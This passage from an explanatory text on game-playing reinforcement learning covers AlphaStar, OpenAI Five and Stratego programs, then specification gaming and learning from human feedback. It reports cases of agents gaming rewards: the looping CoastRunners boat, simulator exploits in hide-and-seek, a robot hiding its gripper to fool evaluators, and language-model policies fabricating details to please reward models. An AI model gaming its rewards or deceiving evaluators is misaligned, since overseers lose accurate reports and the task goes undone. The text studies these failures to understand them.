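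AlphaStar could still select units anywhere on the map and aim more precisely than a person at places outside the camera's view. Wünsch thought its control was excellent but not beyond what a human could in theory achieve. He co-wrote the paper, so the tests of the action limit are better evidence. In the smaller experiments, halving the limit lowered the rating by only 4 points, and doubling it lowered the rating by 129, perhaps because the agents then spent their training perfecting small fights. The final AlphaStar evidently didn't depend on having as many actions as possible. The same may not be true of the January version, which played under looser limits.

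AlphaStar then played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official server, against players who had agreed to be possible opponents. It reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races and was rated above 99.8% of ranked players. It won 61 of its final 90 games. The European server had about 90,000 ranked players, so well over a hundred of them probably still had higher ratings than AlphaStar's average.

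Weaknesses could also easily go unnoticed on the ladder, because AlphaStar's opponents didn't know who they were playing and few could study it over many games. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test did not directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar in repeated play. Komincz said that, as a professional, he could still see some of its weaknesses.

### OpenAI Five and the scale of its training

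OpenAI Five used much simpler self-play than AlphaStar. It played 80% of its games against its current version and 20% against past versions, and it played a past version less often after beating it. It didn't use exploiters, and its policy didn't train on human games.

It made up for this partly with computing power. Training ran from June 2018 to April 2019 and had used 770 petaflop/s-days by the time of its main match, equivalent to a machine performing 10¹⁵ operations a second for 770 days. This figure covers only the updates to the network. Playing the games took a larger share of the budget and ran on as many as 172,800 processor cores.

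The game changed several times in those ten months, and so did the network. Starting again each time would have been too expensive, so the team transferred the old weights into each new version, a process they called "surgery". For example, they could add a new input with all its weights at zero, so that the program initially played exactly as before. They performed surgery more than 20 times. Afterwards they trained a new agent from scratch on the final version of the game. Its training took about a fifth of the computing power used for OpenAI Five, and it won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five, which suggests that repeated surgery had limited how well the original could play.

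OpenAI Five played a restricted version of Dota 2, with only 17 of the 117 heroes and without a few items that let one player control several units. Its item purchases and its choice of which abilities to improve followed hand-written rules. It received the state of the game directly instead of screen images, and it reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, slightly faster than the 250 milliseconds typical of people in simple reaction tests.

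### Rewards and team spirit

A win or loss after 20,000 actions says little about which actions mattered. So the team also rewarded things that players generally consider good. These are some of the rewards:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
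| Dying | −1 | The hero |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero |
| Gaining one unit of experience | 0.002 | The hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero |

The team made the last entry negative because a kill also brings gold and experience, and the total reward would otherwise have been too large. If a kill brings 300 gold and 200 experience, the hero earns 1.8 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 1.6.

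Heroes become much more powerful during a game, so most of the reward would come near the end, and the agent would neglect the opening. To prevent this, the researchers multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for every ten minutes played. Destroying a barracks after 20 minutes therefore earned 6 × 0.36 = 2.16, less than half as much as a win. They also subtracted the average reward of the enemy heroes, so that a team gained nothing from a trade that helped both sides equally.

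The "team spirit" weight, τ, decided how much the heroes shared. If a hero's own reward is ρᵢ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄.

Suppose one hero earns a reward of 2 and the other four earn nothing, so the average is 0.4. With the sharing weight τ at 0, the first hero keeps all 2. With τ at 0.3, it gets 1.52 and the others get 0.12 each. With τ at 1, everyone gets 0.4. The developers eventually wanted full sharing, because heroes can only win as a team. But early in training, sharing makes it hard for a hero to tell whether its own actions did any good, so the developers started τ at 0.3 and raised it to 1. In small experiments, no sharing worked best at the start, but a weight of 0.5 soon overtook it.

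A trained agent's results also improved when later rewards were discounted less, extending the period over which rewards counted from three minutes to between six and twelve.

These rewards could still teach the agents bad strategies. At one stage, all five heroes stayed together on one of the three paths between the bases and fought whoever came. This earned high rewards in the short run but gave up the resources on the other two paths. The developers assigned heroes to paths at random and penalised them for leaving their assigned path, though a later test suggested this had made little difference.

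The extra rewards may not have been necessary. In a small experiment, an agent whose reward depended only on whether it won or lost still learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, though far more slowly.

### OG and the public games

OpenAI Five lost to two professional teams in August 2018. On 13 April 2019, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0.

To look for weaknesses that OG might have missed, OpenAI let anyone play against OpenAI Five online for four days the following week. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games (99.4%), including 3,140 that the human team abandoned. Most of those teams were probably losing when they quit. Excluding those games, OpenAI Five won 99.0%.

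Twenty-nine of the 3,193 teams beat OpenAI Five, winning 42 games between them, so at least one team won more than once. Repeated wins against such a strong opponent are more likely to come from skill or an effective method than from luck. OpenAI Five wasn't learning from these games, so a team that found such a method could keep using it.

### What later work on hidden information needed

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five relied on human games, extra rewards and past opponents to guide self-play. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) argue in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that these techniques help but are hard to tune, have little theory behind them and don't transfer easily to new games. They wanted a learning rule that would itself stop self-play from cycling through the same strategies.

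In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's type stays hidden until it fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands for a player in Texas hold'em.

DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash, changed the reward to slow down the swings. Whenever an agent chose an action, the rule subtracted

η log(π(a)/π_reg(a))

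from its reward and added the same amount to its opponent's. Here π(a) is the probability the agent gives the action, π_reg(a) is the probability under a fixed reference policy, and η sets the strength of the penalty. If η is 0.2 and the agent has doubled the probability of an action, it pays 0.2 × log 2, about 0.14, each time it uses that action. A small advantage is then no longer worth a complete change of strategy.

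With this penalty, the policies settle down, but not at an equilibrium of the real game. DeepNash then made the settled policy the new reference and repeated the process. Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Both players start with a reference policy of playing heads 99.9% of the time. In the first round, they settle at playing heads 89.6% and 26.3% of the time. Further rounds bring both towards 50%, the equilibrium. The method has been proven to reach equilibrium in small games like this, but in Stratego, a neural network only approximates the method.

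DeepNash used no human games and no search. It won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, an online games site. This put it third among the site's players, but it wasn't better than the best human players.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a program called Ataraxos, which also used penalties to damp the swings. Training began with strong penalties and large updates, and both were reduced later. When the researchers relaxed the penalties too quickly, the program improved fast at first, then became predictable, stopped learning and was often easy to exploit.

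Ataraxos also reintroduced search. A second network learned from self-play to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos used this network to generate many plausible arrangements of those pieces, played out candidate moves against them, and adjusted its move probabilities based on the results. This took little more than a second per move.

Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, who has won more major Stratego titles than anyone else. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer could study its play between games while Ataraxos couldn't adapt to his, so the match was a harder test for weaknesses than AlphaStar's anonymous games on the ladder. Still, the result comes from only 20 games against one opponent. The main training run took a week on 16 graphics chips, at about a five-hundredth of DeepNash's computing cost.

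These results don't show that AlphaStar could have succeeded without its league or its human games. A Stratego player moves one piece at a time, so useful moves are much easier to find by chance than in StarCraft. The closest comparison is Generals.io, a simpler real-time strategy game with hidden information. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent in seven days on four graphics chips, using plain self-play and a reward only for winning or losing. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

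Both recent programs still needed an enormous number of games. Ataraxos finished 163 million in training, and its developers wrote a simulator that could make about 10 million moves a second. Straka and colleagues built a simulator that runs more than 40 million frames a second on a single chip.

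## What happens when the score is not what the designers want?

A Go program earns its reward only by winning, which is all its designers want. OpenAI Five also earned rewards for gaining gold and destroying towers, which help a team to win but aren't the aim. A reward that stands in for the real aim is called a proxy. A proxy works as long as the behaviour that earns the most reward is also what the designers want. In several well-known cases, trained agents found other behaviour that earned more reward.

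### The Atari agents and their clipped scores

In 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and others at DeepMind published results for DQN, a learning program they trained separately on each of 49 Atari video games. Its network takes in the last four screens, because a single screen doesn't show which way a ball is moving. For each joystick action, the network estimates the return that would follow, called the Q-value, and the agent usually chooses the action with the highest one.

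The designers wanted DQN to play well, and the score was a convenient proxy because every game already had one. But a good move might earn 1 point in one game and hundreds in another, which made it hard to train on every game with the same settings. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) describes how an earlier version of the program handled this by clipping rewards during training, counting any gain in points as +1 and any loss as −1. The researchers used the real scores only to test the agents. The 2015 agents were also trained on clipped rewards.

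Clipping each reward to at most 1 changes the objective, because the agent now tries to score often instead of scoring a lot. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost at least 100, according to *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016). After clipping, each gives a reward of 1, so an agent that has time to eat either two pellets or one ghost will take the pellets and end up with a lower score.

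Clipping rewards often does little harm in practice, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, although the agent is no longer maximising the score. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* tested Pop-Art, a method that rescales the values the network learns so that clipping isn't needed. Overall performance across 57 games was about the same as with clipping.

Training on the real score doesn't guarantee sensible play either. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents without clipping rewards and found that they concentrated on whatever earned the most points, sometimes at the expense of the game's main aim. In Alien, the agent picked up an item that made it invincible and then went to the place where enemies appear, to destroy them for points, but it couldn't detect when the invincibility ran out.

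### The boat that never finished

OpenAI found a larger gap between the score and the aim in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the goal is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players score by hitting targets along the route and get no points for progress around the course. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explain that they had assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

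The trained agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets again and again, timing its laps to arrive just as the targets reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than a boat can score by completing the course normally. Anyone who looked only at the score would have concluded that it raced better than people, but the human players probably had a different goal, which was to finish the course.

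Some invented numbers show why such an agent has no reason to leave the lagoon. Suppose finishing gives 100 points and ends the race, while circling gives 10 points every 5 steps and can go on for 1,000 steps. Circling then scores 200 × 10 = 2,000 points, twenty times as much as finishing. Discounting doesn't help much. If γ is 0.99 and the boat needs 100 steps to finish, finishing is worth about 37 points at the start of the race and circling about 196.

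Raising the bonus for finishing to, say, 3,000 points would get the boat over the line, but not quickly. If the finish is 50 steps from the lagoon, an agent that doesn't discount can circle for 950 steps, collect 1,900 points and then finish, for a total of 4,900. The designers wanted a fast race, but this reward makes it best to finish as late as possible. They would do better to stop the targets from reappearing. With the larger bonus, they could also subtract more than 2 points per step, since circling earns exactly 2.

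In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. They point out that it can be good news for someone testing a learning algorithm, because the algorithm has found a high-scoring solution that its designers missed, and the fault lies in the task. They also compare such cases with AlphaGo's move 37, which surprised people just as much. We call move 37 brilliant because it helped AlphaGo win, which is what its designers wanted, and not because the behaviour itself differs in kind from an unwelcome surprise.

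### Rewards for going in circles

Reward shaping means adding intermediate rewards to speed up learning, as OpenAI Five's designers did, but these rewards can encourage the wrong behaviour. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. According to their account, quoted in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It earned a reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

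Klassen reduces the problem to a row of positions with the goal at one end. Every move earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. To help the agent, the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward now earns −1 + 3 = 2 and a move back still earns −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it steps forward and back. Without discounting or a time limit, it can earn more by doing this forever than by reaching the goal.

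Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid this. A safe bonus has the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the position before a move and s′ is the position after it. The potential Φ (phi) can be any function that gives each position a number. In Klassen's example, the potential goes up by 3 with each position closer to the goal. A move forward still earns 2, but a move back now costs 1 + 3 = 4. Stepping forward and back therefore loses 2, exactly as it did before the designer added anything.

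The same thing happens in longer loops. Suppose an agent cycles through three positions, A, B and C, with potentials of 0, 10 and 20. The table compares a simple bonus for progress with one based on the potential.

| Move | Bonus for progress only | Potential-based, γ = 1 | Potential-based, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 10 | 10 − 0 = 10 | 9 − 0 = 9 |
| B to C | 10 | 20 − 10 = 10 | 18 − 10 = 8 |
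| C to A | 0 | 0 − 20 = −20 | 0 − 20 = −20 |
| Total for one lap | 20 | 0 | 9 + 0.9 × 8 − 0.81 × 20 = 0 |

The total in the last column discounts the later bonuses, as the return does. In general, arriving at a position adds its potential to the return and leaving it subtracts the same amount, so everything in the middle cancels. After *n* moves, the bonuses add up to

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

A loop ends where it started, so without discounting the total bonus is zero. With discounting, the total for a single lap can be slightly above or below zero if the starting position has a non-zero potential. But as the run gets longer, the first term shrinks and the total approaches −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting position. The bonuses therefore change the return of every policy by the same amount and give looping no advantage over going to the goal.

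For this to hold in games that end, the potential should be zero at every position where the game can end. Otherwise the agent may gain reward by being in a high-potential position when the game ends.

A policy is therefore best with the bonus exactly when it is best without it. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without more knowledge of the task, a designer can't be sure that any other kind of bonus will leave the best policy unchanged. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a potential-based bonus has the same effect on learning as starting the agent with different Q-values. The bonus works like a first guess about which positions are good, which experience can correct.

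The best potential would be the true value function, and an evaluation function like Shannon's is an attempt to estimate something similar. A chess designer could use the difference in material as the potential. The agent would then gain 9 points for capturing a queen and lose 9 points for losing its own.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based bonuses with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found that they sped up learning only marginally. But learning was much less sensitive to the size of the potential-based bonuses, which saves some of the tuning.

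The theorem also guarantees only that a potential-based bonus preserves the best policy for the designer's original reward. Krakovna and colleagues describe the CoastRunners targets as a badly designed shaping reward, but Clark and Amodei used the game's score as the whole objective. The best policy for that score is to circle in the lagoon, and adding a potential-based bonus would not change that.

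### Flaws in the simulated world

An agent can also exploit bugs in the program that simulates the game. Chrabaszcz and colleagues found an example in Q\*bert, where the player hops between platforms and avoids enemies. They trained their agents with an evolution strategy, a simple alternative to reinforcement learning. They made 798 randomly altered copies of a network, had each one play, and averaged the best 50 to produce the next network.

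One of the resulting agents exploited the scoring rules. It waited until an enemy was next to it, then jumped off the platform, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but the points for killing the enemy earned it a new one, so it kept repeating this.

Another agent found a bug. After completing the first level, it hopped around seemingly at random. The platforms began to blink and the score climbed to nearly a million, but the game didn't move on to the next level. The researchers didn't know why. Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade game, said in the BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* that the behavior didn't look right, but he doubted that the arcade version would do the same.

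The agent couldn't trigger the bug reliably, and it got a low score in 22 of 30 test games. The best of the three training runs averaged 263,242 points, while the other two averaged 16,673 and 5,137. The highest average therefore came from a few very high scores, and almost none of the agent's games ended with a score near it.

In Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, the reward was nearly as simple as in a board game. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. At each step, the hiders got +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers got the opposite. The seekers couldn't move for the first 40% of the game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Nobody rewarded the agents for touching the objects. They learned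 by self-play and went through six stages:

| Stage | New behaviour | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | From the start |
| 2 | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | About 110 million |
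| 5 | Seekers ride on top of boxes to the shelters | About 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later still |

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last, because the hiders seemed to have taken away the seekers' only tool. But the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, use the ramp to climb onto the box, and "surf" it to the shelter. This wouldn't work with a real box, but the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't on the ground. If an agent was holding the box underneath it, the box moved too.

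The agents exploited other flaws in the simulated physics. Packt Hub reports that hiders pushed ramps out of the play area and seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a ramp against a wall. In rare cases, hiders took a box and kept running, so the researchers added a penalty of 10 for going too far from the play area. OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* says that agents quite often exploit an environment in ways its builders didn't intend.

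The hide-and-seek reward was not at fault, because surfing did help the seekers see the hiders. Researchers who wanted to find out what strategies would appear welcomed the result, but it would be useless to someone training a robot to move real boxes. Go programs don't have this problem because the rules in the program are the complete rules of the game.

### Do more capable agents game their rewards more?

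By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 cases of specification gaming from existing lists and from contributions by other researchers. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent earned the reward by turning the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

The collection shows that specification gaming occurs in many kinds of task, but not how common it is. Researchers remember and report the striking failures, and they don't submit the runs where the agent behaved as intended. For the same reason, we can't use the collection to judge whether gaming becomes more common as agents improve.

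Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this in four simulated tasks: controlling cars in traffic, setting restrictions during an epidemic, flying a plane in the Atari game River Raid, and giving insulin to a patient with diabetes. They wrote nine proxy rewards for these tasks, each different from what they defined as the true reward. They then trained networks of different sizes on each proxy and measured the true reward.

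| Task | What was wrong with the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was there a sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Weight on health too small | No | No |
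| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| River Raid | Weight on smooth movement too small | No | No |
| River Raid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

Larger networks did worse when a proxy rewarded average speed instead of short journey times. The agent controlled a car that had to join a busy highway. Smaller networks merged and slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, so that the cars on the highway never had to slow down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that merging makes all eleven cars travel at 20 metres a second. If the car on the ramp stops instead, the other ten can travel at 25, and the average rises to 250 ÷ 11 = 22.7, even though the stopped car's passenger never arrives.

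In four of the nine cases, the behaviour changed abruptly once the network reached a certain size. Tests on smaller networks would have given little warning of this. Training time also mattered. In one River Raid test, the true reward rose at first and then fell as training continued.

The results support the claim that more capable agents often game their rewards more, which happened in five of the nine cases. The researchers chose the proxies themselves, so the proportion can't be used to estimate how often this happens in real projects. In River Raid, the penalty for shooting turned out to be harmless. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, which also raised the game score, although some agents found a bug that let them stay alive without shooting by keeping the plane still at the start of the level.

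The insulin case is also open to dispute. The larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, which made treatment more expensive. A doctor could call this a success, but Pan and colleagues counted it as a failure because they took cost to be the true objective, as it might be for a patient who struggles to pay.

Gaming can occur even when the proxy is not obviously bad. In most of the cases, the proxy and the true reward were strongly and positively correlated, and only one traffic proxy had a negative correlation. But a correlation describes only the behaviour that the researchers have measured, so the two rewards can diverge when training produces new behaviour, such as parking on the ramp.

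### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Joar Skalse and others approached this problem mathematically in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022). They call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable, and an agent can safely increase its proxy reward by any amount.

This condition is extremely strict. If the agent may use any policy, including partly random ones, a pair is unhackable only if one of the rewards is constant, meaning that it is the same for every policy and so gives the agent nothing to learn from. Two rewards that always rank policies in the same order, such as a score and twice that score, count as the same reward here.

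A small example shows why random policies make the condition so hard to meet. Suppose an agent has three options:

| Policy | True reward | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 8 |
| C | 10 | 10 |
| C with probability 0.6, otherwise A | 6 | 6 |

If the agent can only choose A, B or C, the proxy is safe, because it ranks them in the same order as the true reward. But if the agent can also choose among them at random, it can switch from the mixture in the last row to B, which raises the proxy from 6 to 8 and lowers the true reward from 6 to 5. Skalse and others found that useful unhackable pairs always exist if the agent has only a limited set of policies or can't act randomly.

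The theorem rules out a guarantee that more proxy reward always means more true reward, but not every proxy will lead to bad behaviour. In the table, an agent that fully optimises the proxy chooses C, which is also best for the true reward. Four of the nine proxies tested by Pan and colleagues caused no fall in the true reward, although they almost certainly fail the condition too. To know whether a particular proxy is good enough, designers need to know which policies the agent is likely to find.

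### Are such faults cheap to find and fix?

None of these agents did any harm. Anyone who watched the boat for a minute could see what was wrong, and the hide-and-seek team added a penalty and trained the agents again. When designers find a fault like this in a game, they lose little more than some computing time and end up with a better reward.

This is a good defence of games as a place to experiment, but it depends on somebody noticing the problem even though the numbers may look excellent. In *EC surprising us again* (University of Tsukuba, 2026), a researcher describes a student's project to evolve virtual soft robots. The best robot's score rose as it would in a successful experiment, and the researcher uses the case to warn against ever relying on numerical indicators alone.

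Designers also find it hard to know when they have found all the faults. In hide-and-seek, surfing appeared about 270 million games after the hiders had learned to lock up the ramps. If the researchers had stopped after 200 million games, they would have had no reason to suspect that the simulator allowed it. The sudden changes that Pan and colleagues found pose the same problem for anyone who tests a small agent before training a larger one.

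Automatic detection might help where people can't watch everything. Pan and colleagues tested three detectors on five sets of agents from the traffic and epidemic tasks. Each detector compared agents with a smaller one that people had checked, to find any that behaved suspiciously differently. They measured how often a detector gave a bad agent a higher suspicion score than a good one, so guessing would give 50%. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one set. On the epidemic task, one scored 88% and another 45%. A designer who didn't already know what kind of fault to expect wouldn't know which detector to trust.

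Outside games, the true reward is also harder to check. For example, a city can count the cars on its highways far more easily than it can find out how long everybody's journey took. And although the real world has no simulator bugs, Krakovna and colleagues argue that designers' assumptions about it can be wrong in the same way. The designers of a traffic system might assume, without thinking about it, that the traffic-light software is secure. If it isn't, an agent could find and use the weakness.

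An agent in the real world may also be able to influence whatever measures its success. The boat in CoastRunners could not change how the game counted points. But a navigation system rewarded for satisfying its users could raise its reward either by giving better directions or by steering people towards destinations that are easier to reach.

Clark and Amodei suggested several ways to rely less on a hand-written score. An agent could infer from many other racing games that the goal is usually to finish. But it might also learn from them that driving off the road hardly matters, and apply that lesson to a game where it matters a great deal. The agent could also imitate people, nearly all of whom would try to complete the course. Or people could rate some of its attempts, and OpenAI thought even a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the boat from going in circles.

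## Can an agent learn its goal from human judgements?

The rules of Go determine who has won, so the designers of a Go program can use the result as the reward. Most tasks have no such rule. Anyone who wants a robot to scramble an egg has to define a good scrambled egg in terms of what the robot's sensors can measure, and the boat in CoastRunners shows how a reasonable-looking score can reward the wrong behaviour. But most people can recognise a good scrambled egg, even if they couldn't write the rule or control the robot's arm themselves.

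### Turning comparisons into a reward

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used judgements of this kind to train agents. People can't rate every action, because an agent may need thousands of hours of practice. The team therefore trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict which behaviour people would prefer, and used its predictions to reward the agent.

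Three processes run at the same time. The agent practises and learns from the reward model's scores. A person watches pairs of one- to two-second clips from that practice and says which is better. The reward model's weights change to fit all the answers so far.

The reward model gives each step a number, and R(A) is the total for clip A. The predicted chance that a person prefers A to B is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))).

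If A totals 2 and B totals 1, the predicted probability that the person picks A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73. Training reduces the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. That is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B, so a surprising answer changes the weights more. Chess ratings similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to predict who will win.

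People sometimes press the wrong button, even when one clip is far better. If clip A scores 10 points higher than clip B, the formula gives almost no chance that a person will choose B, so a single mistaken choice of B produces a penalty of about 10. The team therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. With this assumption, the predicted chance of someone choosing B never falls below 5%, and the penalty never exceeds 3.

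On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons for each game. In Q\*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a driving game, human feedback worked better than the real score. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes a car, so it rarely scores, but people also rewarded it for getting closer to overtaking. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, so small differences between games mean little.

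People judged less than 1% of the agents' experience. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training an agent on an Atari game cost about $36 for five hours of human work at the US minimum wage, and $25 for computing. They also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour. Nobody had a reward function for backflips, so this example shows the method's purpose better than matching a known score does.

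### What happens when the feedback stops

In one test, the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training. On Pong, a simple version of table tennis, some agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies. Early clips probably showed many missed balls and few winning shots, so the reward model learned to penalise misses but not to reward winning shots.

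Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested this more directly in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Their agents began by imitating an expert and then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons. In most runs, a program with access to the game's score made these comparisons. The method beat imitation alone in seven of nine games. The researchers then froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch.

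The new agents did no better in any game, though a reward model that had captured the goal should have made their task easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward rose while the true score collapsed, because the agents had found behaviour that the reward model wrongly rated highly. When the comparisons continued during training, such behaviour soon appeared in the clips and got marked down. The researchers found lasting exploitation only when the reward model was frozen.

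Continued feedback helps only if it is right. Ibarz and colleagues found that 5% to 10% of human labels were mistakes, which did little harm in most games. The labellers' attempts to be helpful caused more trouble. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked agents down for dying, which the game itself doesn't punish, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by missing the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. These labels worked like the badly designed shaping bonuses in the bicycle experiment, although labellers' attempts to help had been useful in Enduro.

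An agent can also learn to fool the person judging it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The developers added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. More comparisons of the original video would not have helped, because people would have kept approving the trick.

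### How hard can you optimise a learned reward?

Language models brought reward models into wide use, because people can compare two answers far more easily than they can write a formula for a good one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far answers can be optimised against a reward model before their true quality falls. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models on these labels.

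The simplest way to optimise a proxy is best-of-n: the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The team measured how far this moves the policy from its starting point with the KL divergence, which is zero for identical policies and grows as the new policy favours answers that the old one rarely gave. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is its square root, the gold reward follows

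R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The table uses invented values of 1 and 0.25.

| Answers to choose from | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Here, choosing from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from 10. The researchers settled on the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces d inside the bracket, and the curve has a similar shape.

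Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the two vary equally and both follow a bell curve. Half of any gain in the proxy is then a gain in true reward, so the true reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never drops. Gao and colleagues suspect that the fall comes from answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if the longer answer was better in every training comparison, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will then write far too much.

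Bigger reward models and more comparisons both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than guessing. A larger policy did not exploit the proxy more, though the team tried only two policy sizes. This seems to conflict with what Pan and colleagues found in their traffic simulation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in methods that train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, so dropping the reward model doesn't remove the problem.

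Retraining the reward model along the way should help, as it did in Atari. If the formula holds in every round, using k rounds instead of one adds βd log k to the final reward. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, but the next gain of that size requires a total of four rounds, and the one after that requires eight. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, but that each round gains less.

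The benefit of more data is similarly limited. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Using 500 times as much data, 300,000 comparisons instead of 600, raises √(log M) by about 40%, from 2.5 to 3.6. Their theory also suggests optimising further as M grows, with the KL divergence rising in step with log M, which about doubles over the same range. The data clearly rule out a gain proportional to M or √M, but for the smallest reward model, √(log M) and log M fit almost equally well. As in the earlier study, the comparisons came from a large model instead of people.

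A reward model can also predict most comparisons correctly and still be a bad target. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, explains that optimisation concentrates on the answers the reward model overrates, however rare they were in the test data. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies on two reward models that were equally accurate and equally unable to check facts. One favoured confident detail, and in 97% to 100% of test questions its policies made up details about things that don't exist. The other favoured signs of diligence, and its policies dodged 67% to 98% of factual questions. Nobody could have predicted from the accuracy scores which fault each model would produce. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in predicted reward reflected no real improvement. In simulations of audits that penalise unearned reward,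 frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones with the same expected penalty.

### Can self-play produce better judges?

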